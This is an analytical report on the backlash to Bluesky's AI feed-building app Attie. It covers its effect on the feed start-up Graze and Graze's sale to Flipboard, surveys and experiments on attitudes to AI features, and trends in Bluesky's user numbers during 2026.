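Trezy doesn't see all competition as harmful, and would welcome another games database that used the same data formats as Cartridge.dev, because both projects would improve the shared data and bring in users. The same argument could apply to Attie, since people who discover custom feeds through it may go on to subscribe to feeds made with Graze, but Bluesky also runs the app in which nearly everyone reads those feeds. Still, if Bluesky had to stay out of every field that a start-up had entered, users would be stuck with whatever the start-up offered. Trezy wanted Bluesky to talk properly to Graze beforehand and to acknowledge the overlap on stage, and didn't ask it to stay out of every such field.

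### Would investors stay away?

The argument is weakest where it goes from the demonstration to predicting how investors will react. Trezy and Lowry both make this prediction, but neither quotes an investor who had turned down a company because of Attie.

Money was also scarce before Attie existed. *Last Week in the ATmosphere* (2024) reported in December 2024 that Skyseed, the first fund devoted to the ecosystem, had $1 million in total for grants and investments. In a post summing up the Vancouver conference's session for founders and funders, Dietrich Ayala called the ecosystem "delicate", with few grants, many first-time founders and no "magical investor money". Nighthaven found that the post drew more reactions than any other from the conference. Ayala wrote it on the day Attie launched, too soon for Attie to have caused the shortage.

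Graze's chief executive, Devin Gaffney, gave two other reasons why raising money was so hard. MacWright's *In the Atmosphere* (2026), published eight days after the launch, quotes Gaffney as saying that the AT Protocol isn't growing exponentially, which rules out most venture capital, and that excitement about AI has used up nearly all the available money. Gaffney didn't blame Attie, though few people had more reason to. But a founder who is still looking for investors would be unwise to tell them that the platform has just become a competitor, so Gaffney's silence doesn't show that Attie had no effect on fundraising.

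Investors would probably judge Bluesky more on its general conduct than on one talk. Trezy reports that other partners described thoughtful conversations in which Bluesky agreed to hold off on features to give their projects room. If that is right, Graze's case was an exception, and other companies faced less risk than it seemed from the talk. But those conversations were private. In public, Graber had written on The Liquid Frontier that the most interesting things on the protocol wouldn't come from Bluesky. That is encouraging, but a founder can't tell from it what Bluesky will build next.

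Trezy's warning could also do some damage as it spread. Rossini shared the "unfundable" passage on Mastodon, a rival network, to argue that the AT Protocol doesn't belong in the same category as ActivityPub, the open standard Mastodon uses. An investor who knew nothing about Graze might be put off just by hearing that developers thought the ecosystem was a bad bet.

Developers kept building. In October, Schneider said that apps on the protocol were growing by 20% a month and that more than a thousand were in use each day. This is some evidence against the gloomiest predictions, but AI coding tools have made apps cheap to build, and many of these may be hobby projects that never needed an investor.

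### "This one is on me"

Schneider answered the criticism on 3 April, three days after Trezy's essay, writing "This one is on me". Schneider said the team had followed a request to demonstrate what was ready to launch, and the result felt like "a consumer product demo" when it should have started a conversation about how the technology could fit into other developers' projects. Schneider credited Trezy and others with pointing this out and promised developers access to Attie.

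Schneider's reply was gracious and conceded Trezy's point about the presentation, but it didn't address the harder part of the complaint, which was why Graze had received so little warning. It didn't mention Graze at all. Trezy had also contacted Bluesky after the conference and learned that the company had expected some developers to be upset. If so, the problem was more than a badly structured talk, because people at Bluesky had foreseen the reaction and still said nothing on stage to address it.

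Developer access could have helped by letting companies like Graze use Attie's technology in their own products. A public discussion with them might also have helped. But when Frazee and two of the organisers reviewed the conference on Off Protocol less than two weeks later, they talked at length about how to support businesses on the protocol and never discussed Attie.

### Flipboard buys Graze

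On 26 August Graze announced that it was joining Flipboard, best known for an app that arranges articles from around the web like a magazine. Flipboard was also developing Surf, an app for reading feeds from Bluesky, Mastodon and other open networks. Surf already used Graze's technology, which brought the two companies closer together, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Silicon Florist. Gaffney and Graze's other employee, Nick Gerakines, who had written the AI-preference format published in April, moved to Flipboard. Graze's service stayed online.

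In Graze's *Better, Together* (2026), Gaffney explained that the many jobs involved in running a company, besides building the product, had slowed the small team down. Gaffney similarly told Jackson-Glidden that he looked forward to working on "the parts that we're good at" and leaving the business side to others. The explanation is believable, since Graze's two other founders had left in 2025, well before Attie, and two people were running a service that had delivered 41 billion posts.

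Dame saw the sale as good news for the whole community. At first it had looked as if Bluesky had Sherlocked some of its own developers (copied their products), Dame wrote in October, but "thankfully, that didn't happen". Dame works full-time as a developer on the network and has a stake in its success, but was also close enough to other developers to notice if they had been giving up.

The sale refutes the worst prediction about Graze, because another company still thought it worth buying five months after Bluesky demonstrated a competing product. Graze's delivery figures don't suggest that its audience left, either. Graze counted 24.5 billion posts delivered in its first year, or about two billion a month. Its home page, *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, later gave a total of 49 billion, which means Graze delivered at least two billion a month between the sale and early December. These are the company's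 own numbers, and they measure how much people read existing feeds, so the number of people building new ones could still have fallen.

It is harder to say whether Attie hurt Graze. Flipboard didn't disclose what it paid for the company. Gaffney told GeekWire that the sale was "a great outcome for the team, the company, and the investors", but founders usually speak well of a sale. Graze was looking for investors in March and found a buyer instead in August. Attie may have scared investors off, or they may have stayed away for the reasons Gaffney gave in the spring. Flipboard's offer may also have been better than anything an investor proposed. An account from someone who considered investing in Graze that spring would help decide between these explanations.

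The sale is even weaker evidence about other start-ups. Flipboard already depended on Graze's technology and could justify buying it to improve Surf, whereas a venture fund needs a company that might become very large. Most small companies on the protocol don't have a customer who might buy them. The Next Web's *Flipboard acquires Graze, the tool for building your own social algorithm* (2026) also points out that nobody has yet proved that curating feeds is a good business. The sale is no evidence at all about founders who heard about the Vancouver talk and decided to build elsewhere.

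It was also early to conclude that Attie wouldn't displace Graze. Attie's feed builder was still a separate beta in September, so the two products had not yet competed for most of Bluesky's users.

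## What surveys and experiments show about resistance to AI features

No one appears to have published a survey of a representative group of Bluesky users about Attie, or about AI at all. The evidence on whether their reaction was unusual therefore comes from surveys of the general public, interviews with a few Bluesky users, and trials of tools that resemble Attie.

Surveys and experiments bear on three possible explanations for the backlash. If users dislike AI of any kind, whoever offers it, making it optional should hardly help. If they object mainly to a company imposing it on them, they should accept it once they can choose and adjust it. If Bluesky has gathered people who are more hostile to AI than average, its users should be more hostile than similar people elsewhere. All three explanations can apply to the same person.

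### What Americans said in 2026

Each year Pew asks Americans whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in late June and found that 52% were more concerned and 9% were more excited. Annual figures from Pew Research Center show that the concerned share rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since.

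A Quinnipiac University poll points to a more recent change. Quinnipiac questioned respondents in the week before Attie's launch and published the results on 30 March, the day the press began reporting the backlash. According to Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026), 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. The two trends are compatible because Pew offers a middle answer, which more than a third of people choose, and someone who moves from mixed feelings to mild pessimism might still choose it.

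Americans are less pessimistic about how AI has affected them so far. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), adult citizens rated AI's effect on their own lives as slightly positive overall. Its ratings were close to those of social media, which 35% rated positively and 30% negatively. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), respondents were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society over the next 20 years than about its effect on themselves.

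| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Adults | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 | AI's effect on society over 20 years | 40% negative, 16% positive |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 5,119 | AI's effect on them personally over 20 years | 31% negative, 23% positive |
| YouGov | 18 February–1 March | 2,177 | AI's effects on their own lives | 26% negative, 30% positive |
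| Quinnipiac, via Newsmax | 19–23 March | 1,397 | AI in their daily lives | 55% more harm than good |
| Pew Research Center | 22–28 June | 3,488 | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited |

These questions are about AI in general, and an app that sorts posts is a very small part of that. A respondent may be thinking of job losses, which 70% of Quinnipiac's sample expected, or of faked videos. Two other results are closer to the complaints about Attie. In Pew's February survey, 71% thought AI would make their personal information less secure, and 3% thought it would make it more secure. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), a national survey by Elon University in May, found that 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people. That worry is particularly relevant to a social network, because people join one to talk to each other.

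So a company that announced an AI product in March 2026 could expect a wary audience almost anywhere in the United States, though the surveys can't show how many of those people would voice an objection.

### Worry and use

Disapproval of AI is a poor predictor of whether someone uses it. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. More than half of Quinnipiac's respondents had used AI to research a topic, though only 21% trusted its information most or almost all of the time. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise describes people who worry about AI but ask it about their health and budgets.

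Pew found that 57% of people under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older people, yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Many users also feel uneasy about their own use of AI. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of language-model users felt at least some of the time that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts.

Some of this use is weak evidence of what people want. Pew found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, more than use chatbots, but people can read these summaries without having decided to use AI. To use Attie, people had to seek it out, join a waiting list and sign in, and a mildly sceptical person who reads search summaries might never take those steps. Only 6% of adults had used Claude, the model behind Attie, so few people would have come to the app already liking Claude.

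Stated preferences about feeds are just as unreliable. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm to chronological feeds* reports that 46% of Americans prefer a chronological feed and 26% prefer an algorithmic one. Among the heaviest users, 44% prefer the algorithm and 38% prefer chronological order. El Malki and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which Meta gave some people a mostly chronological feed. Those people spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. They may have been happier with that feed, but many people who say they dislike algorithmic feeds evidently spend more time on them.

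This gap also exists on Bluesky. *Q3 2025 Pulse Survey Analysis* (2025), a consumer survey, found that control over their own feed was what most attracted current and prospective Bluesky users. Custom feeds offer that control, but most are little used. In 79% of the feeds that Zhou and colleagues examined, nobody who had liked the feed had recently liked a post that appeared there. Users may value having control without wanting to exercise it often. Attie's designers were responding to a wish that Bluesky's users do express, but demand for a tool to act on it may be much smaller.

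### Politics and occupation

Bluesky's users lean left. *Echoes in the Sky* (2026), a study of posts about Donald Trump, cites early research that found a predominantly left-leaning user base. Pew Research Center's *Bluesky has caught on with many news influencers, but X remains popular* tracked 500 people who post about the news. They aren't typical users, since each had more than 100,000 followers on some platform. The share with a Bluesky account rose from 21% before the 2024 election to 43% four months after it. By then, 69% of the left-leaning influencers had joined, compared with 15% of the conservative ones, according to TechCrunch's *Left-leaning influencers embrace Bluesky without abandoning X, Pew says* (2025).

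On Pew's main question about AI in June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean towards either party. Republicans had been the more worried group in earlier years. On this measure, the American left wasn't much more hostile to AI than the right, so left-wing politics doesn't help explain the reaction to Attie.

Democrats do trust companies less than Republicans do on AI. In a February 2026 survey by Pew Research Center, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier the figures had been almost equal. But the figure for all adults was 59%, so even if everyone on Bluesky were an average Democrat, distrust there would be only six points above the national level. Party alone can't make Bluesky's users very different from other Americans,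 and US party affiliation doesn't apply to the many users in Japan, Brazil and elsewhere.

Bluesky may still attract particular kinds of left-leaning people, such as artists and academics. *Paper Skygest* cites a study that identified more than 300,000 academics on the network. They make up under 1% of registered accounts but may be a larger share of the people who post regularly. No comparable count exists for artists.

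A person's occupation also doesn't fully determine their view of AI. *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier interviews in which creative workers judged AI by where in their work it was used and whether its makers had respected consent, credit and payment. By those standards, an artist could reject Claude because of how Anthropic trained it but accept software that helps people find drawings.

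Two creators of Bluesky art feeds interviewed by Zhou and colleagues already ban AI-generated images, and one of them also bans the people who post them. Another interviewee built a popular tool for labelling such images. Both creators with bans use Graze, which offers machine-learning ranking. Their feeds select posts by keyword and don't rely on that ranking, but their rules are about what people post, not how software sorts it.

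### People who don't fit "pro" or "anti"

Mahinpei and colleagues took the closest look at Bluesky users' reasoning, interviewing 20 people between June and August 2026. Sixteen of them used Bluesky, and the rest used only Mastodon. Twelve had some technical experience with the networks. The researchers described seven uses of AI and asked participants to think aloud about each. Four involved writing, editing or illustrating posts. The others were summarising a feed, choosing posts according to a user's stated preferences, and helping a user work out those preferences. The last two are close to what Attie does.

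Few participants accepted or rejected every use of AI. They were generally more comfortable with AI that corrected grammar than with AI that wrote a whole post, because corrections were more likely to preserve the writer's meaning. One participant thought summaries would be useful to moderators who face thousands of posts but pointless in ordinary conversation, where the whole appeal is reading the posts. Another objected to image generators because of their effect on artists, but was less worried about models that people run on their own computers.

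One participant cared most about who controlled the feed. Letting users describe what they want and then change it gives them "more knobs to twiddle", which this person thought was mostly good. It seemed worse to this person for a company with a profit motive to have the same controls. Attie has elements of both cases, because the user writes the request but a company that needs income runs the service.

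Several participants found that they were less opposed to AI than they had believed. One started with "AI bad!" but changed their view. Another concluded that they were "not as anti-AI as I might have thought". The paper's title comes from a participant who disliked the idea of AI summaries until it occurred to them that one could explain why everybody was suddenly talking about something. Others kept the same opinions but stated them more clearly.

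The interviews show that people can sincerely say "I hate AI" and still make several exceptions. This counts against treating Bluesky's users as a bloc, but it doesn't show that most of them are open to persuasion. People who detest AI may not volunteer for an hour's conversation about it, and those who do may sound more reasonable with a polite researcher than they would in a reply to Graber. The interviews also took place months after the launch.

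Mahinpei and colleagues use Attie as an example of why the exceptions matter. People could have blocked it because it relies on a large AI company, because it uses data from across the network without giving them a say, or because custom feeds already existed and a language model added little. Running the model on Bluesky's own machines would satisfy some of those who objected to the AI company, but none of those who thought the model added little. The researchers offer these as possible reasons but didn't ask anyone who had blocked the app.

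### The label and the controls

Experiments can separate dislike of the word "AI" from dislike of a particular product, which surveys can't do, by showing everyone the same product and mentioning AI to only some of them. In 2024 the marketing researchers Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu found in such experiments that people were less willing to buy a product when its description mentioned AI. The effect was stronger for products that seemed risky. Attie is a free feed builder that involves little risk to its users, which suggests a weaker effect, though people who worry about their posts may see it differently. Bluesky could hardly have avoided the word, since it presented AI as the point of the app.

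Older evidence also suggests that control makes people more tolerant of software. In 2018 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even very slightly. Graber's case for Attie rests on a similar idea, that people will accept AI they can direct. But the participants in those experiments were deciding whether to trust a forecast that affected only their own payment. The algorithm wasn't reading their posts, and the researchers didn't ask them to approve of the company behind it.

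Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, ran an experiment much closer to Attie. They asked 400 Americans who regularly used X to describe a feed in their own words. Half then answered questions from a language model about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what tone they liked. The other half received written advice on the same points and described the feed again. A language model then built two feeds for each person from 20,000 Bluesky posts, one based on the first description and one on the second. Participants rated the top 20 posts in each feed without knowing which was which.

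The interview helped, as 48% of those who had one preferred the resulting feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the first feed. Written advice made no reliable difference, with 33% preferring the second feed and 28% the first. People often left out something essential when they wrote alone. One person asked for sports news and got mostly soccer, which they didn't want, until the model asked which leagues they followed.

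For Attie, this suggests that a single typed sentence will often produce a mediocre feed and that a few good questions would improve it, though only modestly. Even after an interview, people disliked more than a fifth of the posts, and some complained that the feed had become repetitive because the model had applied their preferences too literally. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since those who had one rated the posts in their original feed lower than the other group did.

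The experiment provides less evidence about hostility to AI. Both feeds depended on a language model, so it compared two ways of using AI, with no AI-free group. The participants were X users who had agreed to do the task for $11, and anyone who objected on principle could have declined. The participants reported little frustration, which shows that people willing to describe a feed to a machine don't find it unpleasant.

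### Bluesky users who tried similar tools

El Malki and colleagues tested Bonsai, a university feed builder that works much as Attie appears to, with Bluesky users. The 15 participants built 36 feeds in the summer of 2025. Four put in extra work and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with roughly what they got the first time. The other six were disappointed by their first feed and either gave up on it or built another that suited them better.

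Some of those who liked it were very enthusiastic. One participant, who had never used a feed builder and disliked Bluesky's standard Discover feed, called the result "the most interesting my feed has been in a while". People especially liked being able to follow researchers without seeing their political posts. Fifteen of the 36 feeds had instructions to remove or reduce something, often politics or anger. Keyword filters had not worked for this, even for a participant who had muted 30 words.

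Apart from the effort involved, some participants disliked having to state their preferences explicitly. One wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when others had to live through it. Another said that writing a rule about which news to see "just feels bad", although they knew they were already in an echo chamber. People avoid this discomfort with an ordinary algorithm because it infers their preferences from what they click.

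The participants were mostly academics who had volunteered to test an AI tool, but the trial shows that some Bluesky users will use a feed made by a language model. The trial ran on the same network about seven months before Attie's launch, and participants judged the tool mainly by how good the feed was. They were also dealing with a university that had no plans to build a business on the result.

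If Attie lost half of its early users within a week, that wouldn't show that they had rejected AI. Paper Skygest, the feed of academic papers, is a useful benchmark because it has no language model and demands no effort from its readers. It attracted about a thousand people a day without advertising, and many praised it publicly, but about half of its users stopped returning after the first week. The rest kept coming back, and after 16 weeks they were using it only slightly less than in their second week.

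### Which explanation fits best?

General dislike of AI is common enough to account for the number of people who blocked Attie. Bluesky had about 1.5 million daily users in late 2025. If they had felt as Americans in general do, about 780,000 of them would have been more concerned than excited about AI. The more than 140,000 accounts that blocked Attie would be less than a fifth of that number. Even the 14% of Americans who told YouGov that AI had affected their lives very negatively would correspond to 210,000 users. The calculation is rough, partly because many users aren't American, but it suggests that Bluesky's users needn't have been unusually hostile to AI to produce so many blocks, as long as they had a reason to act on a common opinion and an easy way to do it.

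However, dislike of AI as a category doesn't explain why Bluesky users had largely ignored Graze's AI filtering, unless hardly anyone had heard of it. It also doesn't explain why some people who call themselves opponents of AI make exceptions when someone describes a specific use.

Nobody had to use Attie, so resentment at being made to use AI doesn't explain the backlash. The idea that people resent imposed AI better fits those whose posts Attie could read without their consent. A Mastodon user interviewed by Mahinpei and colleagues proposed a "consent model" in which everyone could signal whether AI systems may take in their posts. If lack of consent was the main objection, giving Attie's users more control over their feeds would not address it, because the people objecting were not its users.

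Bluesky plausibly selects for hostility to AI, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Pew's figures show that party politics makes little difference. Experience on the site may matter more. Yan reports that after the Hugging Face dataset of November 2024, many of that company's researchers and developers ended up on anti-AI blocklists because of where they worked. *Bluesky Is Full of Anti-AI Zealots* summarises an account by Mike Masnick, a Bluesky board member, of acquaintances who wanted the network to succeed but were drifting to X because they were mocked on Bluesky for talking about AI tools. If people who like AI leave or keep quiet, those who remain will seem more united than they are, and newcomers will learn which opinion is safe to post. This could happen even if the original users were no more opposed to AI than anyone else.

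This kind of selection therefore explains the tone of the replies better than the number of blocks. Replies to an AI product can be extraordinarily hostile even on a network with an ordinary proportion of sceptics, if the product's supporters have learned to say nothing.

A simple experiment could separate the three explanations. Researchers would describe a feed builder to randomly chosen Bluesky users and to similar people on another network, varying whether the description mentions AI, whether the tool comes from Bluesky or an outside company, and whether it reads only the posts of people who have agreed. If the mention of AI made the biggest difference, the label would be the problem. If consent did, Bluesky could have avoided much of the anger by asking first. If Bluesky's users objected more than the others to every version, the network would be an unusually hard place to launch an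 AI product.

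## Use and activity after the launch

Attie's user base stayed small, which is consistent with the dislike users expressed in replies in March, but Bluesky also limited who could use it. Bluesky has lost a large share of its active users since early 2025, but the decline was already a year old when Attie appeared, and no published figure shows that the launch made it worse.

### How many people use Attie

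Schneider has given two rough figures. In *Conference Takeaways*, six days after the launch, Schneider said thousands of people were on the waiting list. In AT Protocol's August interview, Schneider said Attie had "thousands of users" and Bluesky had millions, and described the difference as roughly a thousandfold. Bluesky's mobile app had 10.4 million users in June, so a literal thousandfold difference would give Attie about 10,000. Schneider was speaking loosely, however, and the real number could easily be 3,000.

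The two statements don't show whether interest grew. "Thousands" in April and "thousands" in August could mean no growth or a fourfold increase, and the April figure was for people who wanted to try Attie, while the August figure was for people who had access. Schneider also didn't define a user, which might mean someone who opens the app every day or someone who signed in once in April.

Bluesky has not published how many people it invited, how many of them came back, how many feeds they built or how many questions they asked Quests. The number of invitations matters most, because 5,000 current users would be a very good result from 6,000 invitations but close to a failure from 100,000.

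Schneider said the small size was an advantage, because a team can try "wacky things" on a few thousand people that it would never risk on millions. Schneider also described using Attie to produce a report every 48 hours on people who say they have raised money or gained subscribers on the network. That is a more plausible reason to keep returning than a feed about folklore, but Schneider's need for such a report is unusual, since it comes from being chief executive of a company looking for income.

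In March, Tangermann doubted that "any serious numbers of users" would adopt Attie even if it were free. By August, Attie had few users by Bluesky's standards, but demand for the app can't be measured while most people are unable to open it.

### More accounts, fewer active users

The number of registered Bluesky accounts kept rising after the launch. Clubic reported more than 43 million at the end of March, the total was 45.6 million in July, and 24matins reported 47 million in mid-October. That is about four million new accounts in seven months, or nearly 600,000 a month. The monthly average in 2025 was 1.3 million, but sign-ups had already slowed to roughly 800,000 a month in the weeks before Attie launched, so the later slowdown continued an existing trend.

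Counts of active users, by contrast, fell. *Bluesky falls below 5 million monthly active users, marking a 67% decline*, a forum post from early March 2026, cites the statistics site bskycharts for a fall from 15.12 million monthly users to under five million in almost exactly a year. Similarweb estimates published by TheWrap show a smaller drop of 27.2% in the year to June 2026. Together with the June estimate, that drop implies about 14.3 million users a year earlier.

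| Date | Registered accounts | Monthly users, bskycharts | Monthly mobile users, Similarweb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | | 15.12 million | |
| June 2025 | | | about 14.3 million |
| End of 2025 | 41 million | | |
| March 2026 | 43 million | under 5 million | |
| June 2026 | | | 10.4 million |
| July 2026 | 45.6 million | | |
| October 2026 | 47 million | | |

The last two columns count different things. Bskycharts presumably counts accounts that post, like or follow, since those acts leave public records. Similarweb tries to estimate how many people open the mobile app, including those who only read. The two columns can't be combined into one series, because that would falsely show Bluesky's audience doubling in the three months after Attie's launch. The same difference may explain why Schneider spoke in August of "millions and millions" of people on the network every day, when the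 figure reported for September 2025 was 1.5 million.

Total registrations can rise while activity falls because the total hardly ever goes down, even when people never return. In *Bluesky tappar användare*, a Swedish article responding to an August TechCrunch report on the shrinking user base, Anders_S (2026) explains why activity declines after every rush of newcomers. All new users count as active at first, but most soon stop using the site, and once fewer people are joining, dormant accounts accumulate faster than active ones.

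Suppose a million people join a network in one month. The next month, 200,000 of them are still using it and only 100,000 more join. Registered accounts have risen 10% to 1.1 million, while active users have fallen 70% to 300,000, even though no established users have left. Anders_S points out that Mastodon went through the same thing and calls the pattern natural.

The explanation works well for the months after a surge but less well for a decline of a year or more, because people who try a site and dislike it usually leave within weeks. Some of those who stopped using Bluesky in late 2025 had presumably been using it for months.

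Some of the apparent losses may also be people who switched hosts or apps rather than leaving. Anders_S notes that people have been transferring their accounts from Bluesky's servers to other hosts such as Eurosky, Blacksky and Northsky. These accounts drop out of the count for Bluesky's servers but remain in the Atmosphere. Similarweb's estimate covers only Bluesky's own mobile app, so it would also miss anyone who switched to another app or the website.

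### Did the backlash cost Bluesky users?

The decline began about a year before Attie. In June 2025, the week JD Vance joined, the newsletter *Bluesky Report* found that monthly users had dropped by around 30% in three months. British and American newspapers were already running opinion pieces about the death of Bluesky. If the newsletter's percentage and the bskycharts figures refer to the same count, Bluesky lost about 11% of its active users a month in spring 2025, and about 8% a month between then and March 2026.

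Similarweb's 27.2% drop can't show Attie's effect, because more than nine of the twelve months it covers came before the launch. A useful comparison would need figures for the weeks before and after 28 March. The closest available evidence is Bluesky's description of its own data, reported by TheWrap. Daily users peaked early in 2025 and fell through much of that year, but the company said the decline had slowed in every quarter since and that the latest three months were the flattest yet. Monthly users rose slightly in August.

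Attie launched three days before the end of the first quarter of 2026. If large numbers of people had left because of it, the second quarter should have shown a steeper decline than the first, but Bluesky says the decline slowed. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and TheWrap's report doesn't include the underlying numbers. However, outsiders can check the trend against public records, so inventing it would be a foolish risk.

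Some users may have left because of Attie even though the decline slowed. Departures usually slow on their own once the least committed users have gone, and the second-quarter decline might have been smaller without Attie. A loss of 50,000 people would also be too small to notice in these figures, at less than half a percent of Similarweb's June total.

The loss can't have been very large, though. Similarweb's estimates imply that Bluesky's app lost about 3.9 million monthly users between June 2025 and June 2026. More than 140,000 accounts blocked Attie in March. Even if all their owners had quit the next day, they would make up less than 4% of that decline. Nearly all of them probably stayed, since people block an account when they intend to keep using the site without seeing it.

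The people who did leave may have reduced activity on Bluesky more than the same number of typical users would have. Anyone who blocked Attie within three days of the launch was probably a frequent visitor, and if a popular illustrator left, thousands of followers would have had less reason to open the app. Researchers could check for this by comparing how posting changed after 28 March among accounts that blocked Attie and equally active accounts that didn't. If the blockers stopped posting at a higher rate in April and May, Bluesky probably lost some of its most active users because of the backlash.

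### Other reasons for the decline

The most important cause of the decline is probably that the numbers started so high. Daily users jumped by 62% in the week after the 2024 election, when people were rushing to leave X, and many of the newcomers were bound to stop using Bluesky once the excitement passed. TheWrap suggests that the peak may never have been a realistic baseline.

Schneider, Bluesky's chief executive, said in August that some newcomers "see that some of the basics are still missing and they leave". This partly supports the users who responded to the announcement of Attie by asking for an edit button. According to Similarweb, Bluesky kept a smaller share of its Android users for 30 days than X or Threads did, though Threads benefits from its links to Instagram and Facebook.

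Other critics blame Bluesky's culture. According to TheWrap, an essay in UnHerd argued that left-wing infighting and denunciation had become concentrated on Bluesky and were making it irrelevant. An earlier example is the row over the journalist Jesse Singal, who joined in late 2024. More than 28,000 people signed a petition asking Bluesky to enforce its rules against Singal, who denied breaking them, and the company declined to ban him.

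Michał Król of City, University of London, who studied moderation across 34 million accounts, told TheWrap that the research had found no strong evidence linking Bluesky's moderation culture to its growth. Growth had depended heavily on outside events such as the election and Brazil's ban on X, he said. Left-leaning and right-leaning users also blocked others at almost identical rates.

If Bluesky's culture does put people off, the reaction to Attie could have deterred potential users who had never heard of the app's feed builder. Someone who was thinking of joining in April and read about the "overwhelming disgust" might reasonably have decided that Bluesky sounded unpleasant. Counts of departures wouldn't include such people, and their absence would be very hard to detect in the rate of sign-ups, which depends on many other things.

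### Are users going back to X?

On 10 October Nikita Bier, an adviser to X who used to lead its product development, wrote that "anti-tech bluesky users" had been "coming back to X in droves the last few weeks". Freedom Bunker's *Bluesky Exodus?* (2026), from a site openly hostile to Bluesky, reproduced the post as proof that the network had failed.

Bier gave no figures. X can presumably see when a dormant account becomes active again, so Bier may have had evidence. But the post also said the returning users were angry because everyone else had got rich, and it reads more like a taunt than a report. Similarweb's estimates don't cover October, but they show X losing 3% of its users, about nine million people, in the year to June, which gives no sign of a large return before the summer.

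Even if Bier was right, Attie is unlikely to have caused the supposed return to X, which took place in September and early October, half a year after the launch and before the October update. Posting on X again also doesn't mean that someone has left Bluesky, since many people, including academics, had kept accounts on both.

### July, August and October

Reactions to the later updates are harder to measure than those in March because nobody seems to have published comparable block counts. Coverage of Quests in July mostly described what the new function did. A quieter response in July would be weak evidence that people who had blocked Attie in the spring had changed their minds, since they would mostly have missed its posts about Quests and could not block it again.

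The best evidence from August is Schneider's session with the Atmosphere's developers, held while Bluesky was letting people into Quests from the waiting list. The host, a Bluesky employee, had sorted the questions by likes and reposts. A question about the edit button came first, and the largest group of questions was about how the company and outside developers would make money. AI came near the end, with one question about the long-term plan for Attie and another, submitted by an AI bot, about what it would take for software agents to hold accounts openly. None of the questions was a complaint about Quests. But people who send questions to a programme about the protocol are mostly interested in building on it, and they had been friendlier to Attie than other users from the start.

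Many users were angry again in October, when Bluesky announced that Attie could make games, quizzes and websites. The developer at dame.is calls the response mixed but writes that many people "eviscerated" the company with its own 2025 jokes about unwanted AI features. In March users had mainly complained that they didn't want such an app, and now they could use the old posts to add that Bluesky had once claimed to agree with them.

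Bluesky promoted the update on X, heise online reported on 16 October. The timing was awkward because a few days earlier the technology blogger John Gruber had written, in a widely shared and criticised post, that fascinating new apps were "being shown and discussed on X and nowhere else" and that little was happening on Bluesky. Dame disputed this, arguing that X is full of talk and people can't build anything there. But by using X to advertise a tool for making apps, Bluesky acted as if Gruber was at least partly right about where the audience was.

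Gruber's post had also restarted an argument about whether Bluesky was dying, which according to Dame comes up at least once a quarter. The Attie update came during this argument, five days after Bier's taunt, so some of the anger in October was probably about the state of Bluesky in general, with Attie as a convenient example.

### Neither the worst fears nor the best hopes

At the end of October, after about seven months, Dame concluded that neither "our worst fears nor our best hopes" for Attie had come true. The fear Dame described was that Bluesky would take over its own developers' work, but Graze's service was still running under its new owner.

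Much of this verdict is due to Attie's small size. An app with a few thousand users can't fill a network of millions with AI-generated content or take many customers from another feed builder. It also can't free ordinary people from algorithms they didn't choose, which Graber hoped it would do. Most of the fears and hopes are about what would happen if Attie became popular, and they will remain untested until Bluesky opens it to everyone or builds it into the main app.

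Dame also quotes Schneider's October figures of 20% monthly growth in atproto apps and 1,000 apps in daily use. At that rate, a number doubles in under four months and grows almost ninefold in a year. Schneider didn't specify whether the 20% referred to the number of apps or the number of users, or how long the growth had lasted.

The count of 1,000 apps also doesn't show how many people use them, because an app counts as active even if only its developer opens it that day. If each app had 50 daily users, together they would have 50,000, a small fraction of Bluesky's audience. The rise in other apps therefore can't yet make up for the fall in activity on Bluesky, unless a few of them are far larger than the rest.
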